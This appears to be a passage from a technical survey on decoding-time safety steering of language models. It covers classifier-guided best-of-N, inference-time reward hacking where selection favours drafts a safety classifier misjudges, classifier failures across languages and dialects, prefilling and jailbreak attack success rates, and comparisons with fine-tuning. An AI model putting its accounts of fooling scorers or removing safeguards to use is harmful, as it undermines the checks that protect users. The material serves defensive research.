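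On HH-RLHF, the value filter reaches a goal of 93% harmless responses at α = 0.45. Raising α to 0.65 appears to add 2.5 points, but that is only five responses out of 200, and detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 1,200 prompts per setting. Without that many, the weaker setting is the better choice because the damage from stronger steering is easier to detect, with the share of unchanged responses falling from 44% to 31%.

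If no setting meets both the safety goal and the limits on damage, the developer needs a better scorer or a different decoding method. The developer also has to repeat the whole procedure when the base model, the rule or the mix of users changes.

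## When the classifier is wrong

The decoder relies only on the classifier's score to detect harm, so it treats a harmful response with a low violation score as harmless. Using more computation for the search doesn't correct this and can make the problem worse, because a wider search finds more texts that the classifier misjudges.

### Redrawing until a draft passes

Suppose a decoder redraws whole responses until the classifier passes one, and the classifier passes 95% of safe drafts and 5% of unsafe ones. If half of the base model's drafts are unsafe, the classifier passes 475 safe drafts and 25 unsafe ones out of 1,000, so 5% of accepted drafts are unsafe. On a harder prompt, 95% of the drafts might be unsafe. Out of 2,000 drafts, the classifier would pass 95 of the 100 safe ones and 95 of the 1,900 unsafe ones, so half of accepted drafts would be unsafe.

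The classifier is equally accurate in both cases. A pass divides the odds that a draft is unsafe by 19 (0.95/0.05), regardless of the prompt or the number of redraws. A second classifier could divide the odds by 19 again, but only if its errors are unrelated to the first one's.

Retries do increase how often the user gets an answer. On the harder prompt, a decoder that refuses after one failed draft gives an unsafe answer 4.75% of the time. This rises to 32% with up to ten drafts and 50% with unlimited drafts. Safe answers become more common at the same rate. If an unsafe answer does more harm than a safe one does good, the best policy on this prompt is to refuse without generating a draft.

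In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the same effect with computer programs. Language models generated versions of each program until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, and the researchers then used a larger set of hidden tests to check whether it worked. Among the programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized wrong programs that passed the standard tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero.

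### Selecting for the classifier's mistakes

Redrawing until a draft passes doesn't change the classifier's error rates. Choosing the draft with the lowest energy is riskier, because it favours drafts that the classifier scored too low. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

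Suppose 99% of the base model's drafts are safe, and the classifier gives each a violation score of 0.05. The other 1% are harmful, but the classifier wrongly gives them a score of 0. The table shows how often the user gets a harmful response from best-of-N and from the target distribution with E = v.

| N | Harmful, best-of-N | λ | Harmful, target distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
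| 8 | 8% | 10 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 47% | 50 | 11% |
| 512 | 99% | 100 | 60% |

The average violation score improves with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only that score would conclude that steering is working. Choosing at random from all drafts that score below 0.1 would keep the harmful share at 1%.

An imperfect score doesn't always cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a score that is too high by the same amount for every response. It still ranks the responses perfectly, so best-of-N works as well as it would with the true score. The damage depends on whether the errors are concentrated in the texts the search favours. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N and several related methods, true quality changes direction at most once as the strength increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall,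 or fall and then rise.

Researchers observed this rise and fall by training small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true quality. With some small models, true quality peaked and then dropped as the number of drafts grew, while the small model's own scores kept rising.

### When a filter meets a reward model

Many systems discard drafts that fail a safety classifier and return the remaining draft with the highest reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that selecting by reward can amplify the classifier's errors. In their simulation, 39% of drafts are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. The reward model's errors are five times as large on the unsafe drafts that pass as on the safe ones, so the highest rewards tend to go to unsafe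 drafts. The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draft to 99.96% with 8,192 drafts.

The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 drafts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and ranked them with a reward model called Beaver. A separate classifier, from HarmBench, labelled the returned responses as safe or unsafe. The unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one draft to 13.4% with 256. With the same drafts and filter but a different reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%.

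The filter accepted the same number of unsafe drafts with both reward models, so the difference came entirely from how they ranked the drafts. With 256 drafts, all the drafts that passed the filter were unsafe 1.6% of the time. An unsafe draft outscored every safe one 11.7% of the time under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork. A developer therefore has to test the filter and the reward model together, since the filter's accuracy alone does not predict the outcome.

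### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The simplest remedy is to stop increasing N or λ when true quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune finds this point using a set of responses with both classifier scores and trusted scores. It can also tune λ in soft best-of-N, the form of importance resampling mentioned earlier. In a test where the scores used for selection were wrong only for the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with roughly 50 or more drafts. The developer needs trusted scores only once, but they must come from people or a better judge.

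Another approach limits how far selection can move from the base model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold, and proposes a form of rejection sampling that avoids this. On school mathematics problems, the new method's accuracy levelled off as N grew, while best-of-N's fell.

Wachi and colleagues adapt this idea to filtered drafts. Let κ be the unsafe share among the drafts that pass the filter, and let C be the average factor by which selection has raised the probability of the response it returns. Then

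unsafe share of returned responses ≤ κ + √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ))

If κ is 5%, the bound is 12% at C = 1.1 and 27% at C = 2. The bound doesn't depend on N, but it is loose. It also never falls below κ, because no selection rule can distinguish the unsafe drafts that the filter let through from the safe ones. In practice, the method can do worse than plain selection. With Skywork and 256 drafts, 8.7% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 6.8%.

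Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that such limits penalise all unusual responses alike, including good ones. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtract the network's prediction error from each response's reward. This error tends to be larger on unfamiliar text, so it serves as a warning sign, much like the free-energy score. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on a set of varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard).

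| How the response is chosen | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Highest reward after penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Lowest penalty, reward ignored | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most ordinary response worked better than any method that used the reward model. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the response that the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom of the ranking.

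Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety too, but they tested it only on reasoning. It may not carry over, because on a prompt that the base model usually answers harmfully, a penalty on unusual text would penalize the rare refusal.

### Hostile prompts: SAFFRON-1

Attackers look for prompts on which safe responses are rare, and redrawing works worst on those prompts. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much additional search can help against an attack that often defeats safety training. They used Llama 3 8B as the base model and the small Llama Guard 3 1B as the scorer. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when every defence had the same computing budget.

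| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

The two ordinary tree searches did worse than best-of-N because they call the scorer at every step, while best-of-N calls it once per draft. Doubling the number of branches in beam search cut the success rate from 78% to 56% but multiplied the computation by 2.6. SAFFRON-1 is also a beam search, but it avoids most of this extra computation by scoring all possible next tokens in one call, as Rashid and colleagues do.

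In tests by Qiu and colleagues, widening the beam search kept lowering the attack success rate. On Harmful HEx-PHI, the rate fell by about eight percentage points per doubling, from 82.7% with one partial response in the beam to 49.7% with 16, and was still 33.6% with 64. The responses were at most 32 tokens long, so these figures exclude any harmful content that would have appeared later in an answer.

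Some of the steered text was safe but odd. One refusal described the model as "a professional ethics enthusiast" and another described it as "a human rights advocate". A safety score isn't designed to penalise such claims.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the scorer's outputs are unreliable for tokens that never occur in its training data, so they prevent the decoder from using those tokens. The ban covers non-English tokens, for example, so a decoder with this rule may be unable to answer in some languages.

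### Other languages

A classifier can be accurate in English but inaccurate in other languages. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 detected 58% of the unsafe prompts in one multilingual test set and 29% in another. It detected 57% and 64% of the unsafe responses, which matter more for steering.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages on hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults, and on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The table shows results for two of the systems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard.

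| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

In English, a pass from Qwen3Guard divides the odds that a sentence is hateful by 8.6. In romanised Hindi, it passes 80% of harmless sentences and 77% of hateful ones, so a pass divides the odds by only 1.04. If half the drafts in the acceptance example were hateful, 10% of the accepted ones would be hateful in English and 49% in romanised Hindi. Raising λ would not help in romanised Hindi, because the score contains almost no information about which drafts are hateful.

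Qwen3Guard also has its lowest rate of false alarms in romanised Hindi, so reporting only false alarms would make it seem to serve those speakers best. Larger models didn't close the gap. In nine of the languages, the chance that Qwen3Guard ranks a hateful sentence above a harmless one rose from an average of 65% for a small version to 81% for the large one, but it stayed below 60% in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

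These guards are built to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, so the test uses them outside their intended task. Two of the three authors also work for a company that builds safety systems. The figures are better evidence of differences between languages than of how the guards perform in normal use.

Training data in the right language usually helps. *CultureGuard* (2025) compares two guards built on the same underlying model. The guard trained on English data averaged 64.2 across languages, while the one trained on multilingual data averaged 81.7. *IndicGuard* (2026), trained on ten Indian languages and English, scored only about 0.01 lower in the Indian languages than in English on a scale from 0 to 1, though the test data was of the same kind as its training data. Including a language in the training data is not enough, however, since PolyGuard was trained on both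 Arabic and Hindi. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) suggests that some failures are specific to particular prompts in particular languages, which an average score for each language would hide.

### Dialects and minority groups

Steering can also damage harmless text. In 2021, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* tested several ways of making language models less toxic, including classifier-guided decoding in the style of PPLM. All of them lowered toxicity but made the models worse at continuing text in African American English. The paper traces this to the training data, in which the label "toxic" often coincides with that dialect or with mentions of minority groups. A classifier trained on such data learns to penalise both, so the decoder steers away from them.

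Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar loss for text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. They also found that, after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier's remaining high toxicity scores. The acceptance example shows why this is likely. If 1% of the remaining text is toxic and the classifier flags 95% of toxic text and 5% of harmless text, then 84% of what it flags is harmless, so steering harder mostly removes harmless text.

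The problem extends to reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on pairs of responses in mainstream American English and in an automatic translation into African American Language, a newer name for the dialect. The models picked the better response four percentage points less often in the dialect, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model ranked a refusal above a response that supplied a PIN when the prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN in mainstream English, but reversed that ranking when the same request was in the dialect.

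All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream versions of the responses. On 2,365 pairs written by people, however, only six models favoured mainstream English, while nine favoured the dialect and two showed no significant difference. The automatic translations sounded less natural, which may account for part of the original preference. The evidence for lower accuracy rests on the same translations, so a developer should repeat the test on real prompts from speakers of the dialect.

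A classifier that unfairly gives a dialect worse scores makes the same mistake on every draft in that dialect. This is harder to deal with than the random noise that Einbinder and colleagues added to their value filter's scores, because random errors differ from one draft to the next.

### A test plan

**An unrelated judge can reveal mistakes that the classifier misses.** In the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, Llama Guard had passed every response that the system returned. If it had also been the judge, the unsafe share would have been zero at every N. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, it was as high as 13.4%. Stroebl and colleagues make the same point about their programs, whose faults would have gone undetected if the standard tests had also been the final test. A judge with a different name may still be related to the classifier. For example, Llama Guard 3 1B supplied the training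 labels for SAFFRON-1's scorer, so the two are likely to share mistakes.

**People should check samples of both the judge's "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts.** Suppose the judge calls 40 of 1,000 responses unsafe. People read all 40 and agree that 30 are unsafe. They also read 200 of the other 960 and find four unsafe ones, which suggests about 19 among the 960. The estimate is then 49 unsafe responses instead of 40. The plausible range is wide, from about 37 to 78, because people found only four unsafe responses among the 200. Native speakers should check responses in dialects and in languages other than English.

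Results should be reported separately for each attack, language and dialect, as well as for prompts whose unsteered responses are safe and those whose unsteered responses are unsafe. Each row should show both missed violations and false alarms. With small samples, some languages will look worse than others by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten languages all have a true error rate of 10% and 100 test cases each, the best and worst will still differ by about nine points on average. Detecting a language that is truly ten points worse takes about 200 cases per language for each kind of error.

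For each response, the decoder should log the score of every rejected draft, the number of draws and whether it used its fallback. A high number of draws is a warning sign that the accepted response may be unsafe. Suppose that 5% of drafts are unsafe on half of the prompts and 95% are unsafe on the other half. With the classifier from the acceptance example, 5% of the responses accepted on the first draw are unsafe. Half of those accepted on the tenth draw are unsafe, because nearly all of them come from the prompts where 95% of drafts are unsafe.

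Together, these records help to locate a fault.

| Symptom | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Violation scores improve with N or λ, but the judge finds more unsafe responses | Selection favours the classifier's mistakes | Lower N or λ, or choose at random among drafts that pass |
| Unsafe responses have low violation scores even without steering | The classifier misses this kind of harm | Label examples and retrain; search settings won't help |
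| Unsafe responses have high violation scores | The decoder found nothing better, or its fallback let them through | Go back further before redrawing, or refuse |
| The unsafe share rises with the number of draws | The base model rarely answers these prompts safely | Set a lower limit on retries, then refuse |
| Finished responses get correct scores, but the decoder intervenes too late or too often | The prefix scorer is inaccurate | Compare V with how often the base model finishes those prefixes safely |
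| Harmless prompts get more refusals or blander answers | False alarms, or steering that is too strong | Add harmless look-alikes to the training data, or reduce λ or c |
| One language or dialect does much worse than the others | Its text is unlike the training data | Collect examples from its speakers |
| People often overrule the judge | The judge is unreliable on this material | Replace the judge before changing the decoder |

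## How decoding-time steering compares with fine-tuning

Developers usually make a language model safer by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning can have the same target distribution as decoding-time steering, so the choice between them depends on how closely each one approximates that distribution and what resources it requires.

### The same target

The standard kind of safety training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first fine-tunes the model on good example answers, then trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model's weights to make the following quantity as large as possible:

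average reward − (1/λ) · KL(q‖π)

Here q is the model in training and π is the model from the first stage. If the energy is the negative of the reward, this quantity is −F(q), where F is what the target distribution minimises. RLHF and decoding-time steering therefore have the same optimum, π(y|x)·exp(−λE(y))/Z(x).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for this optimum without a separate reward model. For any two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, and the formula for the target gives

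E(rejected) − E(chosen) = (1/λ) · [log(p(chosen)/π(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/π(rejected))]

In the Bradley–Terry model, the left side is the log-odds that people prefer the chosen response. DPO replaces p with the model being trained and adjusts its weights until the right side fits the preferences in the data. Suppose λ = 1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The energy gap is then log 4, which corresponds to an 80% chance that people prefer the chosen response. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) explains that, for safety training, the chosen response can be a refusal and the rejected one can contain harmful content.

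Fine-tuning stores an approximation of the target in the weights, whereas a decoder computes a new approximation for every response. Fine-tuning has a large advantage when the base model rarely writes a safe response. Suppose one in 100 of the base model's responses to a harmful prompt is safe, compared with 95% under the target. A model that has learned the target well writes a safe response in a single draw 95% of the time, but 20 drafts from the base model have only an 18% chance of including one. However, the same fine-tuned weights have to handle every prompt, including prompts unlike any in the training data, while a decoder can use more computation on a particular prompt.

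### A price for harm

Ordinary RLHF uses one reward for everything people like about a response. Safe RLHF trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. According to *BSO* (2026), the method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. SafeDPO, a simpler related method, adds safety labels to the preference pairs and then trains much as DPO does.

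Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, moved the Safe RLHF problem from training to decoding. Their method, LARA, gives each response the net score

r − μc

where r is the reward, c is the cost and μ is a "shadow price" for harm. (The paper writes λ for the price and 1/β for the steering strength.) The energy is the negative of this score, so the target distribution is proportional to π·exp(λ(r − μc)).

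The remaining problem is to find the lowest penalty weight that keeps the average cost within the limit. Raising the weight never raises the average cost under the target distribution, because that average falls at a rate of λ times the cost's variance, which can't be negative. A binary search can therefore find the weight by repeatedly trying the midpoint of the possible range and discarding the half that can't contain the answer.

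Suppose the base model is equally likely to give a dangerous answer (reward 3, harm score 1), a careful answer (reward 2, harm score 0.2) or a refusal (0 for both). The average harm score must not exceed 0.3, λ is 1, and the search covers penalty weights on harm from 0 to 4. At a weight of 2, the average harm score is 0.43, which is above the limit. The search moves up to 3, where the average is 0.30. A weight of 4 would also meet the limit, at 0.22, but it would reduce the average reward from 1.83 to 1.65 and raise the share of refusals from 17% to 21%.

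In the experiments, the calibration set had 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each from the base model. The search for a safety penalty reuses these 40,000 responses and changes only their weights for each penalty it tries, so it needs no new text. Chittepu and colleagues repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the set, which took about two minutes. As a precaution, they used a penalty near the top of the resulting range.

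The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at different limits. Best-of-20 chooses the response with the highest net score. A lower cost means a safer response, and costs can be negative.

| Limit on average cost | Price | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
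| −5.00 | none is high enough | – |

The trade-off worsens steeply as the limit approaches the safest output that selection can get from this model. A developer can therefore also use it to decide when to stop adjusting the decoder and change the model.

The theory describes the target distribution, but best-of-N always takes the top-scoring draft, so its average cost can differ from the predicted value. The limit applies to the average cost over all prompts, so many very safe answers can offset a few severe failures.

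### LARA against Safe RLHF and SafeDPO

Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA with fine-tuning on the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They first used supervised training to teach both models to follow instructions, then used the resulting models as the base models. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. They tested Llama on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts and Qwen on 256, so the Llama results are the stronger evidence.

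Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness for Llama. Best-of-20 sampling with LARA's cost weight came close to SafeDPO. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless when a separate pair of reward and cost models judged the responses, and the two methods were about equal when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

The token-level methods did worse. ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding were all more harmless but less helpful than the supervised model when scored by the reward and cost models. Controlled decoding was the best of the three, and it did much better with GPT-4o-mini as judge. All three used a steering weight of 2, and tuning the weight separately for each might have improved the results.

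The effect of the harm penalty also depended on the judge. Under the reward and cost models, best-of-20 was very harmful with a penalty of zero, and raising the penalty from 0.6 to 2 reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with the penalty. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that both GPT-4o-mini ratings tend to reflect overall quality, which would hide a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and they recommend the reward and cost models instead.

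That explanation is plausible, but a low correlation doesn't show that a judge is accurate. The judging models come from the group behind BeaverTails, which also supplied the training data for the scorers inside the decoder, so the two sets of models may share mistakes. The most reliable conclusion is that Safe RLHF ranked first, because it did so under both judges. It also used less compute per response than best-of-20, which generates 20 responses and scores each with two models.

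### Sampling the optimum without training

LARA avoids training the language model, but it still needs trained reward and cost models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, avoid training altogether. Their method, Energy-Guided Test-Time Scaling, estimates the average of exp(−λE) over possible completions by writing some of them:

1. Draw several candidate segments from the base model.
2. Write a few complete endings for each candidate. Three worked well in the tests.
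3. Average exp(λ × reward) over each candidate's endings.
4. Choose a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its average, and continue from there.

The paper recommends dividing a response into four or eight segments. With a single segment and a very large λ, the method becomes best-of-N. The method's output approaches the target as the numbers of candidates and endings grow. To save time, a version called ETS-IS uses a smaller model to write the endings and corrects for the difference between the two models' probabilities.

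The tests covered mathematics, science and programming. An ending received a reward of 1 if it reached the same final answer as the majority of endings and 0 otherwise, so the method needed neither a reward model nor the correct answers. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B. GRPO is a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt during training.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA | HumanEval | Average | Relative time |
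|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.0% | 89.4% | 34.3% | 58.5% | 60.6% | 1 |
| Fine-tuned with GRPO | 69.2% | 91.0% | 37.9% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 1 |
| Best-of-N | 65.2% | 94.1% | 38.9% | 67.1% | 66.3% | 5.2 |
| ETS-IS | 66.2% | 91.8% | 38.9% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 5.3 |
| ETS | 72.4% | 94.2% | 38.4% | 71.3% | 69.3% | 7.4 |

ETS beat the fine-tuned model by 3.4 points on average but took more than seven times as long. Ordinary best-of-N matched the fine-tuned model. These figures are each method's best results within a time limit, which favours methods with more settings to try.

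The result does not carry over directly to safety. A majority vote is a sensible way to choose the answer to a mathematics problem, but it would favor harmful answers on prompts that the base model usually answers harmfully. A safety version would need to use a classifier's score as the reward, so it would be subject to the classifier's mistakes.

### Why the comparisons disagree

An earlier comparison also favoured decoding-time steering. Mudgal and colleagues tested their prefix scorer against three kinds of fine-tuning, including DPO and PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Safe RLHF uses. They sampled several candidates for each block of text and kept the highest-scoring one. When the aim was longer responses, this method gave more reward than any of the fine-tuned models at the same KL divergence from the base model. Six candidates per block did about as well as choosing among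 50 complete responses. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the block method also won far more comparisons than PPO at the same divergence.

This is consistent with the success of Safe RLHF in the LARA tests, because the two studies used different measures. Mudgal and colleagues measured how much reward a method gains for a given amount of change to the model. Chittepu and colleagues compared the final helpfulness and harmlessness, however far each method had moved from the base model. The first measure matters more to a developer who wants to preserve the base model's behaviour. Neither measure includes the extra computation per response.

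However, *EnchTable* (2025) provides weak evidence against steering during decoding. Its method restores safety to fine-tuned models by adjusting their weights. The paper also tested two alternatives that work during generation, using a coding model. One restricts the choice of tokens and the other adds a fixed safety reminder to the prompt. Both made the model moderately safer but noticeably worse at coding. The evidence is weak because neither alternative steers with a separate safety classifier.

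### What each approach costs

| | Fine-tuning | Decoding-time steering |
|---|---|---|
| Main expense | Training before deployment | Extra computation for every response |
| Changing a limit or weight | Usually another training run | Changing a number, sometimes after recalibration |
| Adding a rule | New data and another training run | A new or retrained scorer |
| Access to the model | Its weights, or a tuning service | Text alone for best-of-N, and token probabilities or internal states for other methods |
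| Effect on other abilities | Possible on any prompt | Possible wherever the decoder acts |
| Removal by whoever runs the model | Further training, or an attack | Using an ordinary decoder |

For a busy service, the computation that steering adds to each response soon totals more than fine-tuning would take. In the EnchTable tests, DPO took 18,112 seconds, or about five hours, and a version that trains only a small set of added weights took about half as long. Suppose an ordinary response takes one second on the same hardware. Best-of-20 adds 19 seconds of computation per response, so it exceeds the full DPO run's time after about 950 responses. A small probe that adds 10% to each response does so after about 181,000.

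These sums leave out the data, failed training runs, testing and the scorer. Chittepu and colleagues used four A100 processors to train Safe RLHF and two for SafeDPO, but they also used two to train the reward and cost models for LARA. Li and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as unstable and sensitive to its settings, so counting only one successful run may underestimate the computation it needs.

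Steering has a clear advantage over fine-tuning when a rule changes often. With LARA, a developer who wants a stricter limit on harm can reuse the scored calibration responses and find a new penalty weight in minutes. A new kind of harm takes longer because the model that scores harm has to be trained on it. Replacing the base model does not always require a new scorer, because prefix scorers transfer to some extent between base models, as Mudgal and colleagues also found.

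Decoding-time steering is easy to remove, which can be an advantage or a weakness. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it with an ordinary decoder, without the steering. Safety training stays with the weights, but it is fragile too. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) cites evidence that later fine-tuning damages safety more readily than other abilities. An attacker who runs the model may not need to train it at all, and can instead write the first words of a harmful answer and let the model continue.

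On a hosted service, users can't change the weights or the decoder, and the company can use removable safeguards to offer different levels of access. For example, Anthropic released one model in two configurations in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had additional safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked those additional safeguards.

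### A small tuned model that guides a large one

A developer can also fine-tune a small model and use it to steer a large one. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to return to a refusal even after a response has begun harmfully. They then used it to guide models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The method builds on speculative sampling, in which the small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This is faster than having the large model generate them one at a time. The method also uses the share of drafted tokens that pass as a warning sign of an attack. The two models usually agree on ordinary questions, but the share falls during an attack because the large model tends to comply and the small one to refuse.

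The decoder scores each candidate token by mixing the two models' probabilities:

large model's probability + α · (small model's probability − large model's probability)

While agreement between the large and small models is high, the method mainly considers tokens that both rank highly, with α = 0.3 for Llama 2. When agreement falls below a threshold, it considers tokens that either model ranks highly and raises α to 0.8. If the large model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1 and the small model gives it 0.9, the mixed score is 0.34 in the first mode and 0.74 in the second.

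The table compares this method with fine-tuning the large model on similar safety data. The attack supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Model and method | Successful attacks | Mathematics score | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 34.2% | 15.9 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 4.5% | 11.6 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, guided | 5.8% | 13.7 | 0.89 |
| Vicuna 7B, original | 68.8% | 24.6 | 1.00 |
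| Vicuna 7B, fine-tuned | 26.7% | 11.0 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 7B, guided | 10.3% | 22.4 | 0.92 |

Guidance was about as safe as fine-tuning for Llama and safer for Vicuna, and it lowered the mathematics score less. It also caused fewer unnecessary refusals. On harmless questions that touch on sensitive topics, the original Llama model refused 20.0% of the time, the guided one 20.8% and the fine-tuned one 29.6%. Unlike most of the methods described here, guidance made generation faster, by up to 29% with the 13-billion-parameter Llama.

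The paper scores mathematics by word overlap with a reference answer instead of checking the result, so the score is a limited measure of mathematical ability. On the larger Llama, guidance lowered the score from 32.3 to 26.5. With Vicuna, guidance was slightly worse than fine-tuning against some other attacks, perhaps because the small model's conversational style differs from Vicuna's. Guidance also requires the two models to share a vocabulary.

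### Training a model to suit its filter

The opposite combination fine-tunes the language model to work well with a classifier that will check its output. The obvious way is to penalise the model whenever the classifier flags a response. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this pushes responses to just below the cut-off, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. Their method, Boundary Guidance, instead uses the reward

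helpfulness + |v − 0.5|

where v is the violation score and 0.5 is the cut-off. A response with a score of 0.45 gets 0.05 from the second term, while one with a score of 0.05 gets 0.45. So does one with a score of 0.95. This seems strange for a safety method, but the filter can easily catch an obviously harmful response and replace it with a refusal.

Ball and Haupt trained four models with responses of at most 96 tokens. GPT-4.1 then rated what the user would see after filtering. The table compares the trained models with the original models, with the same filter applied to both.

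| Model | Harm, original | Harm, trained | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

Harm fell in every case, and helpfulness changed little except in the smallest model, where it rose. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from avoiding the cut-off. Ball and Haupt got mixed results when they compared the full method with training on the helpfulness reward alone. Training on |v − 0.5| alone did at least as well as training on the helpfulness reward, but it made the smallest model refuse almost everything.

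The method also depends on a capable classifier. With a 2-billion-parameter guard and no helpfulness reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. More seriously, Ball and Haupt warn that if a classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, the training may produce more of that harm. A model trained this way could also be riskier without its filter, since the reward doesn't discourage obviously harmful text.

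Their tests used a filter that blocks responses. A decoder that redraws might also benefit from clearer verdicts, but it would need more draws if the model wrote obviously harmful drafts more often. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, study how to train a model for a particular decoding method. Ordinary training improves the typical single response, whereas best-of-N needs at least one very good draft in a set. They derive training objectives for several decoding methods and report that models trained this way gain substantially more from extra computation during generation.

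### What developers have published about deployed systems

Google has described a form of guided resampling in its consumer Gemini app. According to Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, Gemini drafts several versions of a response and checks each one for safety. It then ranks the remaining drafts by quality and shows the user the best one or more. Wachi and colleagues found that, in this design, ranking can favour unsafe drafts that the filter missed. The overview doesn't give the number of drafts or any error rates, and it may be out of date.

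Google's safety guidance also suggests retries. When a check finds harmful output, developers who build on Google's models can either show a prepared message or try the prompt again, which may produce a safe response. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes the more common arrangement of fixed filters, content filters with adjustable thresholds, and a Gemini model as an additional filter.

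The small probes that some steering methods use are already used to detect misuse, though detection alone does not steer a model's output. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its findings informed the deployment of such probes in public versions of Gemini. Combining a probe with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

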